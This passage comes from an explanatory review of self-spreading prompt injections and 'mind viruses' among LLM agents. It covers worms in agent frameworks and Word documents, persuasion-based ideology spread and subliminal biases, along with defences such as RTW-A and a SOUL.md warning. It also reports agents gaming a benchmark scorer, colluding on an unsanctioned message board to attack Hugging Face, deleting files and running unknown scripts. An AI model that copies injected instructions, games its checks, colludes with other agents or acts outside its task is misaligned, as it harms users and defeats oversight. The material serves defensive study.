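The researchers then looked for these settings in OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub. None of the 82 files they could read enabled the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. Of 36 backups of users' configurations, 29 required authentication to reach the agent, but authentication does not stop a worm that arrives through an approved channel. People who publish their configurations may not be typical, and only 14 files came from active deployments. Even if the 36 backups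 were a random sample, the absence of the sandbox in all of them would be compatible with nearly 10% of users enabling it.

### Moving the worm to Hermes Agent

Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, is a separate program that also loads SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and third-party skills. The worm infected it in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% through skills on OpenClaw with the same model.

Two features of Hermes seem to have made the attack harder, though neither stopped it. Hermes scans skills for more than 65 suspicious patterns and blocked the original payloads every time, so the researchers had to rewrite them. The rewritten versions passed without a warning. Hermes also loads a skill's full text only when a task calls for it, so the payload could take effect only in a suitable conversation.

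The web-page route was left out because Hermes blocks access to internal network addresses. A real attacker would use a public address, so the omission is not evidence that Hermes is safe from malicious web pages.

The researchers ran all of these tests on their own machines, so nobody was harmed, and they reported the weaknesses to OpenClaw's developers before submitting the paper.

### Files that a timer reopens

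Many personal agents have a heartbeat, a timer that regularly wakes the agent to check a file of pending tasks. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, used the heartbeat to spread an attack with no human involvement after the first message. An agent reads the message in a shared channel and saves its instructions in the task file. At the next heartbeat, the program puts the file into the model's context, and the agent posts a new copy of the message to the channel, where another agent reads it and repeats the process.

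The attack travelled three hops in each of three open-source agent frameworks. It also travelled three hops in a chain that crossed from one framework to another. The frameworks were real, but the researchers owned all the agents and accounts and used no real user data. They withheld the frameworks' names while the developers worked on fixes. The paper reports 100% success with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but doesn't give the number of trials, and both models are now old. It also suggests that the worm could take over every reachable agent within minutes if heartbeats were frequent, but it reports no times.

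Zha and Wang also tried to make prompts withstand the rewording that weakened AgentWorm's direct messages. One language model wrote candidate prompts, another summarised and paraphrased them as agents might, and a third judged whether the result could still persist and spread. They say the optimised prompts kept more of their effect, but they publish no figures. If they are right, some of the decay in *AgentWorm* may come from its fixed, hand-written wording, and an attacker could reduce it by optimising the prompts.

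### Where the text enters the context

Zha and Wang wrote a program to find files that could carry a worm. It reads an agent framework's source code and traces every path from a stored file to the model's context. It found 31 such files across the three frameworks. The frameworks loaded 26 of them as part of the user prompt, where a person's requests normally go, and five as part of the system prompt.

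Models followed instructions injected into the user prompt more often than those injected into the system prompt. The paper rates compliance as "high" for the user prompt and "lower" for the system prompt, but leaves the measurements for a later version. It offers two explanations. Models may treat the user prompt as commands to carry out now and the system prompt as background, and text just before the model's answer may have more influence.

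This is a little surprising, because developers train models to give the system prompt priority when instructions conflict, though an extra item on a task list needn't conflict with anything. The kind of file may also matter more than its position. The carriers in the user prompt were mostly files such as task lists, while those in the system prompt described the agent's identity, memory and policies. An agent is likely to act on a task list wherever it appears. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to put the same text in both positions.

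### Why reading can be the dangerous step

In ordinary computer security, reading a file mainly threatens confidentiality, and writing to one threatens integrity, because it can change what a program does. Zha and Wang argue that agents reverse this. Malicious text in a file does nothing until a model reads it, but reading it can change the model's next decision. In their notation, the writing, return and action of memory poisoning form the dangerous sequence

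W(f, t₁) ≺ R(f, t₂) ≺ A(t₃), with t₁ < t₂ < t₃.

Here ≺ means "comes before". W is a write that puts attacker-influenced text into file f. R is an exposed read, which puts the contents of f into the model's context. A is a high-risk action, such as changing memory or messaging another agent.

The paper presents it as an empirical finding that reading files is more dangerous than writing them, but its experiments don't compare the two. When the researchers disabled file writing in one framework, the worm could still spread but couldn't persist. To persist, a worm must be both written to a file and read back. The argument is better understood as a reason to control when a model may reread a file, which most permission systems don't do.

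### A defence against re-entry

Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, does this by labelling content as tainted if it came from outside, or if the model wrote it after reading outside content. The program that runs the agent then applies different rules to different kinds of content:

- The agent may write to ordinary files, but the program won't show the model a tainted one while the agent can still take high-risk actions. A simple checking tool may read the file and return an error code.
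- Core configuration files are sealed, and only an authorised update from outside the agent can change them.
- New memories go into a holding area. The program promotes an entry to trusted memory only if it has a fixed format and meets limits on source, scope, authority and lifetime.
- The model may read emails, web pages and other agents' messages. Afterwards, the program blocks high-risk actions or requires approval for them.

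For a single file, the rule allows any number of exposed reads followed by any number of tainted writes (R\*W\*). A read after a tainted write breaks it.

The paper proves that under RTW-A no attack can complete the dangerous sequence, however many files or agents it passes through. The program blocks saved attacker text from re-entering a model that can do harm, and a model that reads attacker text arriving for the first time can't act on it. The proof assumes that the program sees every read and every high-risk action, that labels are never lost and that the model can't remove them. An agent with a shell command that bypasses the program would break the first assumption.

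Zha and Wang applied the RTW-A protection to one framework and say it blocked every attack without disrupting legitimate work. They don't report how many ordinary tasks the protected framework completed, and they are withholding the figures on delay until disclosure is complete.

The burden could be considerable in a network of agents, because RTW-A classes sending a message to another agent as a high-risk action. The invented company's mail reader reads outside text all day, so under a strict reading of the rules it would need approval for every summary it sent to the orchestrator. The company could avoid this by having a fixed program extract only the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. That would also stop the demand for the customer list, but the orchestrator would not see anything unusual that a genuine supplier had written.

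### Word documents that infect other documents

People can also spread a self-replicating prompt by sharing files. In July 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy disclosed a way to make such a prompt spread between Word documents through Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) explains that the attacker writes the prompt in tiny white letters on a white background, which readers won't notice. Copilot removes colour and font size before processing the document, so it reads the hidden instructions like any other text.

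According to Måløy, quoted in Willison (2026), when someone uses the document as source material for a new one, Copilot may take the hidden instructions as part of that person's request. It may then change the draft accordingly and copy the instructions into it. The new document can infect others even if the attacker's original is gone. In Joos's example, a market analysis from the internet leads Copilot to manipulate a financial report.

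This attack doesn't need an agent with memory, because the document stores the instructions, or an agent that can send messages, because people choose the source documents and share the results. It will probably spread more slowly than a worm in a group chat, but it can move between companies whose AI systems aren't connected, because people send documents from one to the other. An infected report from a trusted colleague also looks like normal work, because the colleague sent it as part of their job.

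Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, he got past an April fix by rewording the instructions, and Microsoft made a second fix on 14 July. iTnews also says the attack survived a model upgrade. If rewording was enough to defeat the April fix, it probably recognised particular wording without changing how Copilot treats instructions in source documents. If the July fix works the same way, rewording could defeat it too.

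This is the only attack in this section demonstrated on a commercial office product. CyberInsider describes it as a proof of concept, published after 144 days of coordination with Microsoft, and no victims are known. Måløy says that Copilot "may" copy the instructions, but not how often it does.

### Assistants connected only by documents

Måløy's attack spreads to a new document only if someone bases that document on an infected one. An assistant with lasting memory, like those in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, can also carry the instructions into documents on unrelated subjects. Those assistants ran on the real OpenClaw program, but the users, their tasks and their documents were simulated.

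The main tests used 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, in settings such as customer support, healthcare administration and party planning. Each simulation began with one poisoned document. The researchers had tuned the attack separately for each model on other groups, and they kept its wording unchanged during the tests. The tests included the attacker's outside service, which supplies fresh copies of the attack.

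| Model | Assistants that stored the attacker's goal | Runs that reached a second assistant in a chain | Runs that reached a fourth | Estimated chance of each further hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 98% |

The last column corrects for simulations that ended while the attack was still spreading. At 71% per hop, about half of the remaining chains on GPT-5.6 Luna would end every two hops. At 98%, few chains on DeepSeek-V4-Pro would end on their own.

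An assistant can store the goal without causing harm. The goals ranged from preferring a soft drink to repeatedly running software chosen by the attacker. But 96 to 100% of infected assistants also sent documents to the attacker's service, which would be a serious leak in a real company whatever the goal.

When an uninfected assistant read an infected document, it adopted the goal 69 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. But only 18 to 55% of its reads were of infected documents, because infected assistants often left the attack out of what they wrote. The spread therefore depended heavily on which documents people read.

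In the larger simulations, with 30 assistants each, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most active fifth caused 69% of infections. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 infections in that run traced back to it. Wiping an assistant's memory wouldn't end such an outbreak while the document still circulated. A company checking documents could start with the most widely read ones.

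### How much the outside service matters

The researchers argue that the assistants do the replicating and the attacker's service only cleans up the copy. An infected assistant has to retain the goal, write it into a new document, send the document to the service and check what comes back. They say the attack would work the same way without the service, but less accurately. The mechanism would be the same, but without fresh copies the attack weakened with each hop. It is realistic to assume such a service for OpenClaw, which lets agents fetch pages from any public web address by default.

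The effort needed to develop the attack also varied. An AI agent, steered by people, did most of the searching for effective wording. It needed 4,002 test jobs before the attack on GPT-5.6 Luna met the researchers' standard. They stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point, about one run in five reached a second assistant. They conclude that stronger models make such attacks more expensive but not impossible. This fits the result for Luna but is still a guess for Grok.

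A standard classifier caught all the infected memory entries from the main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. It checked whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user. The attack had been tuned to spread, not to evade classifiers, so an attacker who knew about this check might get past it.

### OpenAI's self-replicating injections

OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI uses it in training its products to resist such attacks. According to Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, the company disclosed on 25 September 2026 that this work had produced self-replicating prompt injections.

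CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) quotes the disclosure at length. OpenAI found the injections in June, during training of GPT-5.6. In the set-up OpenAI describes, replication was one of the attacker's assigned goals. The injection had to make the target model repeat it in an output that others could read. *Share-Borne AI Virus* says that the injections "emerged" in training, which could be misread to mean that replication appeared by itself.

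OpenAI gave three examples:

- An email led an assistant to change how it wrote its reply and to quote the whole email, including the instructions, for the next reader.
- A false system warning in a dataset led a model to delete a report and copy the attack into a file.
- A Slack message led an agent through a series of related messages, away from the user's task, until it contacted someone the attacker had chosen and forwarded the injection.

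The hops in the Slack attack, which OpenAI calls "multi-hop", are successive reads by one agent, not transfers between agents. The examples meet MITRE's definition of self-replication, but they don't show that a second agent would follow the copied prompt. *AgentWorm* and *Share-Borne AI Virus* are better evidence of that because they followed infections through several agents.

GPT-Red also refers to several attackers here. A smaller model of the same kind, based on GPT-5.4-mini, found the email and file attacks, and its target was also based on GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.5, working in OpenAI's coding program Codex, found the Slack attack against another copy of GPT-5.5. The examples therefore provide little evidence of how often OpenAI's newest models would copy an injection.

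All the emails, files and messages were part of simulated training tasks. OpenAI saw no effects outside those tasks and no sign that such injections had contributed to a real incident. Ordinary injections aimed at agents have already appeared in public. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing them within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but the count doesn't show whether any agent followed or copied them.

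OpenAI now trains future models against self-replicating attacks and expects those models to resist them better. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna in *Share-Borne AI Virus* can't be used to check this, because OpenAI hasn't released those future models yet. Cross reports that outside commentators want companies to go beyond training and limit which agents can write and send things, which would help even if a model still follows the injection.

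## Goals and beliefs that spread between agents by persuasion

An agent can also change another agent's goals openly, by persuasion. Suppose the mail reader in the invented company tells the orchestrator that suppliers would settle disputes faster if they could see the customer list, and gives plausible reasons. The orchestrator agrees, writes the policy into its notes and recommends it to the other agents. No email contained a hidden command, and there may be no attacker, because the mail reader could have come up with the idea itself.

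Persuasion means that an agent adopts a goal or belief because another agent openly argued for it. An argument between two legitimate agents contains little that would trigger a filter for commands or for text impersonating the user. Banning such arguments would make the agents less useful, for example by preventing a coding agent from convincing another that a design is wrong.

The boundary between persuasion and prompt injection is unclear in practice, because one message can contain both reasons and orders, and it is hard to tell which influenced the model.

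### A team of coding agents

*Mind Viruses* (August 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL, defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. The definition includes self-replicating prompts, but the experiments focus on ideas that are sent in open messages and spread only if the receiving agent accepts them.

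In the first set of tests, six agents worked on a shared programming project for 30 turns each. Five were ordinary coding agents. The sixth had a system prompt that gave it an ideology to spread, and it could only send private messages. It could write to all the others in the fully connected arrangement but to only one in the separate arrangement, so there the ideology needed two hops to reach the rest of the team.

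Two of the ideologies, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, were fairly harmless. The harmful ones were AI supremacy over humans and global dominance by one country, which the researchers tested with China, the United States and Germany. Another model, Kimi K2.5, revised the infecting prompts over several generations, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best.

Each coding agent had a private memory file. At the end, the program warned the agent that its context was about to be wiped and gave it one more turn to write down what mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the file from 0 to 3. Only a 3 counted as infection, and to get one an agent had to develop its own arguments or projects. An agent that just retold a story about whales got a 1.

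In the fully connected arrangement, the idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The idea of AI welfare spread on all of these models except DeepSeek V3.2, which didn't write it to memory, apparently because it couldn't. In the separate arrangement, the ideas usually failed at the second hop, so they seldom reached the rest of the team.

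Infected agents sometimes abandoned their work. When the creed was AI supremacy and the agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, they wrote start-up scripts that repeated the creed and programs that copied it into other files. In one trial out of 20, they also sent requests to the cloud service that hosted their machine. Agents commonly discussed converting or "purging" teammates who hadn't joined, even when both agents in the conversation had started out uninfected.

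Some of these results may not show persuasion. The AI welfare prompt told the infected agent to ask others why arguments that biological minds are special fail, and what concrete right machines are owed. The scoring rules gave a 3 for proposing concrete protections. GPT-5.4's memory, as quoted in the paper, reads like notes on its answers to those two questions, and all the coding agents had instructions to record ideas from teammates. An agent can answer such questions and record its answers without coming to support AI welfare.

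The AI supremacy prompt is doubtful for a different reason. It told the infected agent to order its teammates to stop their assigned work and acknowledge five "imperatives". A filter for commands would have a good chance of catching such an order, so this test is closer to prompt injection than to persuasion.

### A chain of agents with wiped contexts

Constant repetition can sustain ideas in a small team. To see whether ideas could also spread across a large, loosely connected network, the researchers connected agents in pairs. Each agent had its own computer and ten turns to talk or work. It began its next meeting with an empty context, so an idea could survive only in the agent's files. One was a SOUL.md file like OpenClaw's, which the agent could edit and the program put into the system prompt. The agent had to open its other files to read them.

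The most successful viruses in this set-up carried an action. There were four:

- creating a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency
- altering git, a program that tracks versions of code, so that it marked every file the agent committed
- deleting files from the user's home directory
- running an installation script from an unknown source

The researchers developed these four viruses on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the viruses usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash as well. A fifth virus, meant to steal secrets, never spread on Haiku. An agent counted as infected if its files contained the virus and would probably lead it to spread the virus the next time it started.

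| Where the spreading agent kept the virus | Share of spreading agents | Infected the next agent | Failed to pass it on | Next agent didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The first agent in each chain, which the researchers infected by hand, succeeded in spreading the virus 61% of the time. Later agents that kept the virus outside SOUL.md usually failed because they overlooked or ignored it when they woke up. When they tried to spread it, they succeeded about 55% of the time, compared with 71% for agents that kept it in SOUL.md. So keeping the virus in SOUL.md helped it spread mostly by making agents more likely to try.

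For the virus to have a reproduction number above 1, an infected agent has to meet about two others at the 55% rate and about six at the 17% rate. Preventing agents from editing SOUL.md might therefore slow such a virus considerably, although the researchers didn't test this.

### Which agents accepted the idea

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the viruses even when the researchers put them in its own SOUL.md. It deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its SOUL.md said only that its soul was not yet defined. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5. More capable models tended to resist better, but capability alone was a poor predictor of resistance.

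Agents with no task and no defined identity were the easiest to infect. A vivid personality didn't protect agents, and one with a pirate persona installed the unknown software. Coding tasks did reduce the spread, mainly because leftover project files distracted infected agents from mentioning the virus. This protection is unreliable because it depends on the agent being distracted rather than recognising a threat. An orchestrator might not be distracted in the same way, because its task is to write to other agents.

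Agents were also much more suspicious when their instructions described the contact as part of a social network. They found the same message less convincing from a stranger on a network than from an agent the program had simply connected them to.

### What is left after ten or twenty hops

Ideologies changed as they travelled. The prompts developed for the coding team either failed in the chain or arrived distorted, so the researchers developed new ones. Even then, many lost their content within ten hops:

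- A prompt about American dominance turned into a concern for the stability of the Linux computers that the agents ran on.
- A call for AI rights lost its position on rights and kept only the idea of a "chain of minds" that treat each other as real.
- AI supremacy became a plan to wait until humans decided what the agents should do.

The agents reworded the ideas and combined them with the helpful character described in OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md. Infection rates didn't fall as the ideology weakened. The agents kept passing on a message, but its content became more agreeable to them. No harmful ideology spread on Haiku 4.5.

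The evolutionary search countered this drift with versions that told each agent to copy parts of the text exactly. These versions preserved most of their ideology over ten hops, but they are nearly the same as self-replicating prompts, and the copied text gives filters something fixed to look for. An attacker can avoid this by relying on argument alone, but then the goal may change as it spreads.

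The four action viruses also included a request to copy them exactly. In a longer test, the researchers ran them for 20 hops, with 20 meetings at each hop, and erased every file except SOUL.md in between. All four were still spreading at the end. The git and file-deletion viruses barely changed because altered versions soon died out. The installation virus lost much of its text. Some copies of the cryptocurrency virus stayed fairly close to the original, while others became completely different.

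Some of the surviving versions infected more agents than the original when tested in 50 new meetings each. Successful changes included naming a particular agent as the source, adding a growing list of agents that had carried the text, and softening the text's orders. The paper takes this as a sign of natural selection, but the evidence that these viruses adapt is still weak. With 50 meetings, the margin of error is as much as 14 percentage points either way, and the best of several versions will tend to look better than it is.

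Many of the prompts shared an odd vocabulary of resonance, nodes, protocols and lost memories. Kimi K2.5 used most of these themes about as often in its first drafts as in the evolved versions, so selection was probably not the main cause. Removing the themes weakened the harmful ideologies in particular, but some prompts spread well with few of them. A filter for the vocabulary would catch many of this study's examples but be easy to evade.

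### A one-paragraph warning

The most effective defence in the study was a short paragraph at the end of SOUL.md. It warns the agent that a fair number of other agents carry mind viruses, which it describes as patterns of thought or goals that try to spread themselves. It tells the agent to recognise them, resist them and help stop them. It also tells the agent to treat a request to do something and pass it on to the next agent as a mind virus, and to refuse it.

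With this warning, none of the action viruses spread. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean its own SOUL.md.

The researchers then tried to develop viruses that could get past the warning. They ran 15 generations on Haiku 4.5 and tested more than 150 versions, and the model that revised the prompts could read full transcripts of the failures. No version got beyond one hop. The paper singles out only one version as able to infect even one agent, which it did about 5% of the time. That version presented the copying as a practical tip for keeping notes between sessions.

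The warning probably works so well because every virus the researchers could produce needed an explicit request to pass it on. Without one, infected agents stopped spreading it. This gives the defender a clear sign to look for, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The attempts to get past the warning used only one model as the target.
- The search method wasn't very strong. Without any warning in place, the main evolutionary method had failed to find a file-deletion virus that spread on Haiku, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then found one.
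- Legitimate requests can fit the warning's description. An orchestrator might ask a subagent to use a new file format and tell the others. The tests measured how often viruses spread, not how often warned agents refused ordinary work.
- *AgentWorm*'s tests of written security rules were less encouraging, since those rules slowed the worm but didn't stop it.

The warning also applies less directly to an argument that never asks the agent to repeat it. If the mail reader convinces the orchestrator that sharing the customer list is good policy, the orchestrator may recommend the policy to other agents because recommending policies is its job.

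### The search for mind viruses on Moltbook

The researchers built a local imitation of Moltbook to test social networks safely. An infected agent had to write a post that would infect another agent, which then had to write an infectious post of its own. Some posts infected one agent, but no virus spread from that agent to another, even when its message was harmless. Agents distrusted the posts, and those that accepted the idea mixed it with other things they had read.

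The researchers had some success only when they combined the message with ordinary malicious software. If an agent ran the attached installation script, the script overwrote its SOUL.md, so the agent didn't have to copy anything itself. This version completed one hop about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% of the time on GPT-5.4.

The researchers also searched 1.4 million real Moltbook posts, collected up to 18 March 2026. Removing one large spam campaign left 700,000. A keyword search reduced these to about 35,000, and from those Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked out about 2,000, by some 400 authors, that seemed intended to spread something. They then looked for other posts with the same links, phrases or general meaning.

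They found several attempts but no convincing spread from agent to agent. In the most prominent case, posts asked agents to write in a certain forum, remember to keep doing so and attach the whole invitation to future posts. Seven accounts produced most of the traffic, and they posted so regularly that one person probably ran them all. The invitation drew in some other agents but didn't spread beyond them, and activity died out soon after the seven accounts stopped.

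A mock religion called Crustafarianism attracted more independent posts, which continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down. It was also popular with people online, so some agents may have posted about it because their owners were interested.

This is fairly good evidence against a large outbreak of explicit mind viruses on Moltbook in that period. It is weaker evidence about persuasion in general, because the keyword search looked for things like requests to repost or to edit SOUL.md. The search would probably have missed agents repeating a belief in their own words without such a request.

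### A bias carried by numbers

Persuasion leaves an argument that someone can read, but a bias can also spread without one, as Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues found in *Thought Virus* (2026). They used subliminal prompting, in which apparently unrelated text changes a model's preferences. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, is told to love the number 613, it becomes more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers found such links by trying all 1,000 three-digit numbers.

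They then arranged six agents in a line and told the first to share its love of the number. Each agent wrote to the next. Afterwards, they asked each agent 200 times for its favourite animal. They discarded the fewer than 1% of conversations in which an agent had mentioned the target animal.

Talking about any number can change the agents' answers, so the table compares linked numbers with random ones. It shows how many times as often agents named the animal after conversations about linked numbers as after conversations about random numbers, averaged over ten linked numbers.

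| Animal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 217.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The bias weakened with distance. At the sixth agent, the difference was statistically significant for three of the ten animals. An answer can also be many times more common than normal and still be rare. With the strongest number, the first agent named lions 1,386 times as often as an agent that hadn't taken part in any conversation, so the normal rate was at most about 0.07%. The sixth agent named lions 9.4 times as often as normal, which is still under 1% of answers.

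Weckbecker and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions to test whether the effect could make agents less truthful. In a line of three agents, they compared numbers linked to good answers ("truthful") with numbers linked to bad ones ("deceitful"). The third agent's average accuracy was 74.2% with the truthful numbers and 73.8% with the deceitful ones. The model scored 78.7% without any conversation, so almost all of the loss came from having the conversation, whichever numbers were used. The version listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, *Thought Virus*, replaces "viral misalignment" in its title with "spreading subliminal biases", which fits the results better.

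The researchers argue that this attack would evade both content filters and paraphrasing, because the messages never mention the target and their exact wording doesn't matter. Their main experiments didn't test either defence. The messages must still contain the number, though, and one praising 613 enthusiastically might look strange to a reader. The links between numbers and targets also differ from model to model, so in a network of different models, an agent might pass on the number without acquiring the bias.

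### Agents that recruited one another

In July 2026, agents recruited each other on a large scale without an outside attacker. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and had intended to isolate them. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

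Many of these agents already wanted to trick the automatic scorer into passing them before anyone recruited them, because unnoticed faults in the benchmark made their tasks impossible. Greenblatt (2026) describes the attack as an offshoot of their shared effort to cheat. The agents hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked.

When the attack began, 533 agents had already been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them quickly took part. Hundreds switched from other projects after one agent posted a method and another showed that it worked. Agents that arrived later joined the attack very soon after finding the board.

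The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers". This looks more like persuasion than injection, since nobody had to disguise the plan as a user's request.

Some agents applied direct pressure. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. It often appointed "recruiters", which looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. A recruiter might argue that the agent's score was already lost, but the experiment's result could save hundreds of others. METR saw some agents crash or end their own runs in these experiments.

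The 90% figure describes agents that were already cooperating on a way to cheat, and some of them may have helped only briefly, so it doesn't show how easily a typical agent can be recruited. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents, which they acknowledge are often unreliable, to read the transcripts. They couldn't query the internal OpenAI model mainly involved, so they couldn't test how its agents would have behaved without the recruiting messages.

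### Whether contagion is the right model

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, published by Tencent's Zhuque Lab in September 2026, proposes that incidents like this one develop like epidemics. First, an agent comes up with an unsafe plan by itself, which the paper calls accidental mutation. Contagion occurs if other agents see the plan, adopt it and pass it on. An agent recovers if it recognises the problem and stops. The group gets out of control when the plan spreads faster than agents recover or operators isolate them.

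Agents may be unlikely to start something unsafe but quite likely to continue it. Suppose each of 1,000 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of inventing an unsafe plan. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A safety test that ran a single agent 100 times would have about a 90% chance of producing no unsafe plan. If most agents adopt the plan when they see it, that test would badly underestimate the risk to the group.

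To measure the willingness to continue, the researchers built 20 scenarios in which an agent could carry out a prohibited action. They tested four model set-ups in three ways:

1. With a normal task, the agents did harm in 0 to 5% of cases.
2. With a direct malicious request, they did so more often.
3. With a record of unsafe work already in progress and the instruction to continue, they did harm in 40 to 95% of cases. This was 5 to 45 percentage points more than with the direct request.

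With 20 scenarios, each one accounts for five percentage points, so the smallest of these differences means little. The larger ones suggest that agents that usually refuse harmful requests do so less reliably when the work has already begun. But the tests presented the unsafe record as the agent's own history, whereas the agents on the message board received messages from others, which the paper acknowledges may have less influence. The paper also says its tests don't show an unsafe plan spreading by itself from agent to agent.

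The epidemic model fits some of what happened in July. Agents joined soon after they encountered the plan, and many then worked to involve others. But the agents could have behaved similarly without contagion. They had similar instructions and the same kind of problem with the same scorer, and many ran on the same model. The Tencent researchers mention common inputs and independent discovery as possible reasons why so many agents ended up on one board.

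The attack itself is harder to explain by independent discovery, since agents took it up after a working method appeared on the board. But they may have picked up mostly information, because an agent that already wants to trick the scorer can use a new method without adopting a new goal. In the whale experiment, by contrast, the coding agents started with no interest in whales.

On a message board, unlike in a chain of private conversations, one post can reach hundreds of agents at once, and they can all act on it even if none of them passes it on. The reproduction number is a poor measure of that kind of spread, because it counts how many agents each new recruit brings in. To find out whether posts that reached many agents at once or recruitment from one agent to the next mattered more, investigators would have to trace what each agent had read before it joined.

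Activity fell on 12 July after many runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators METR identified. METR doesn't know why so many stopped at once. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer. There is no sign that most of the agents' goals or beliefs had changed, so the end of the attack doesn't look much like recovery either.

These explanations call for different precautions. If agents pick up unsafe goals from each other, developers can train them to resist, or add a warning like the one in *Mind Viruses*. If agents join because a plan helps with something they already want, a warning might do little. Removing impossible tasks and stopping agents whose reasoning shows they are trying to cheat would be more useful. If a few coordinators drive the spread, operators could stop those first, although METR saw other large coordinators become more active as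 the original one sent fewer assignments.

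## Delegated credentials, borrowed privileges and impersonation

An attacker who has the right credential doesn't need to inject instructions into a model. A credential is what a program presents to prove that it's allowed to do something, such as a password, key or OAuth token. Agents hold many credentials because they work in other people's mailboxes and databases, often when those people are away.

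Services handle a request in two steps. Authentication establishes which person or program is making it, and authorisation decides whether that party may do what it asks. Delegation complicates both steps, because one party acts for another with some of the other's rights. When the records agent queries the customer database for Anna, a clerk in accounts, the database could check Anna's rights, the agent's rights or both.

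"Identity abuse" covers at least four problems, which need different repairs:

| Problem | What happens | What the service's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | An agent uses its own valid authority for someone who lacks it | The right agent making a permitted request |
| Token theft | An attacker presents somebody else's credential | The right credential, perhaps from an unusual address |
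| Impersonation | A service accepts an attacker's claim to be somebody else | The name of the person impersonated |
| Lost delegation chain | Agents pass a request along until the last service can't tell who first asked | Only the last agent, or only the first user |

A delegation chain can get lost even when every agent is honest. The case of the supplier's email involved both a lost chain and a confused deputy, because the orchestrator's request to the records agent did not show that the idea had come from outside.

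### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short account of an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

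One user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy finds all the obvious fixes unsatisfactory. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to its own directory, but someone with a right to that directory might want the output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and the list of protected names would need updating whenever somebody added one. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two, and not all authority concerned files.

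Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources and could not specify which one it was using. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a file name. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in a formal model that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different (*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*).

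*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents, but they are harder to apply to an agent than to the compiler. Tymshare's programmers knew which parts of the code wrote statistics and debugging output, so they could attach the right authority to each. An orchestrator's model produces its requests from a context that mixes Anna's instructions with the supplier's. If the orchestrator holds capabilities for both the invoices and the customer list, the model can still use the wrong one. Capabilities protect the list only if something other than the model decides which capabilities the job requires.

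### One request under three designs

Suppose Anna asks the orchestrator to settle the supplier's query about an unpaid invoice. She is allowed to read invoices and the customer list, but not the salaries in the same database. The supplier's email again contains the demand for the customer list. The data the attacker can get depends on which credential reaches the database.

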